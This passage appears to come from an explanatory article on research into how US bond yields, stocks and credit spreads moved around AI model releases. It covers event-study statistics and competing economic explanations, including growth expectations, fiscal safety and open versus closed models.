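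Half of the release dates are in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi handled this with a regression that explains each day's change in yields by how many days before or after each release it falls. To test the result, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and counted how often yields moved as much around those. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. They also split the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI on the website Metaculus moved earlier or later. The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many maturities at once.

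| | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | Random dates | 4% | 13% |
| | Shifted yields | 8% | 15% |
| 17 dates when forecasts moved closer | Random dates | 0.7% | 4% |
| | Shifted yields | 3% | 12% |
| 13 dates when forecasts moved further away | Random dates | 98% | 74% |
| | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong that yields fall within three weeks of releases that seemed to show fast progress. It is weaker that they stay down for six weeks, since more unrelated news enters the longer window. The fall mostly begins 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access, though something else moving bonds could also explain the early start. The result does not depend on any single release, such as GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but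 it loses statistical significance when certain pairs or trios of dates are dropped.

The total is also hard to believe. Thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points add up to three points, yet long-term yields were no lower at the end of 2025 than in November 2022, so other forces would have had to push them up by about three points.

Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 mostly moved around the releases as they did around random dates. That seems odd if bond investors were learning about AI, but Nvidia's shares move so much on ordinary days that a modest effect would be hard to detect. Corporate credit spreads widened around the releases that seemed to show slow progress, as expected if lenders think companies need AI to succeed.

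### Why good news about AI might lower yields

*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, concluded that model releases had led investors to expect less growth, to worry less about extinction, or both. The economics blog Marginal Revolution answered "No" to the question in the paper's later title. The 2025 version covered 2023 and 2024 and included DeepSeek. By MIT Sloan's count, it had 15 release dates, about half as many as the 2026 version.

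The new version draws almost the opposite conclusion from similar movements in yields. Because yields fell mainly when progress was faster than expected, Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but they leave open how investors expect it to affect growth. Their simple model requires implausibly large changes in expectations. To account for the movement in yields around the average release, expected annual growth must fall by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance must fall by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability.

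Other explanations do not require pessimism about growth. AI might make shareholders richer while workers fear for their wages and buy safe bonds. Or the gains might go to wealthy people who save most of their income, which would increase demand for bonds. Neither explains why yields did not rise after disappointing releases, but Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases were not really disappointing. In another Metaculus forecast, the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the "faster" releases and still rose by 0.5 points around the "slower" ones.

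*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) gives a more optimistic account, in which faster growth would bring the US government more tax revenue and make its large debt safer. A government bond's yield includes some compensation for the risk that public finances worsen. If a model release raises the safe rate by 0.05 percentage points but lowers that compensation by 0.15 points, the yield falls by 0.1 points even though investors expect more growth.

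If good AI news made US government debt safer, default swaps on that debt should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern. Corporate spreads should have widened if only government bonds became safer. They did not, though good AI news may have made companies safer too. The swap evidence is not decisive, because a government that can print its own money is more likely to let inflation reduce its debts than to default openly, and default swaps don't insure against inflation. Long-term inflation expectations did seem to fall around the releases, which fits the fiscal account. But yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the fall in yields.

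Open models complicate all of these explanations. Björkegren found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight ones. One possible reason is that a closed model's profits go to a few owners, while an open model lets many companies and users share the gains. Ordinary savers who expect to benefit have less need for safe bonds, which would push yields up. The fiscal explanation would need an extra assumption, such as that Chinese open models reduce the profits the United States can tax. Andrews and Farboodi's average barely changed when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, but a few open releases could hardly outweigh 30 dates for closed ones.
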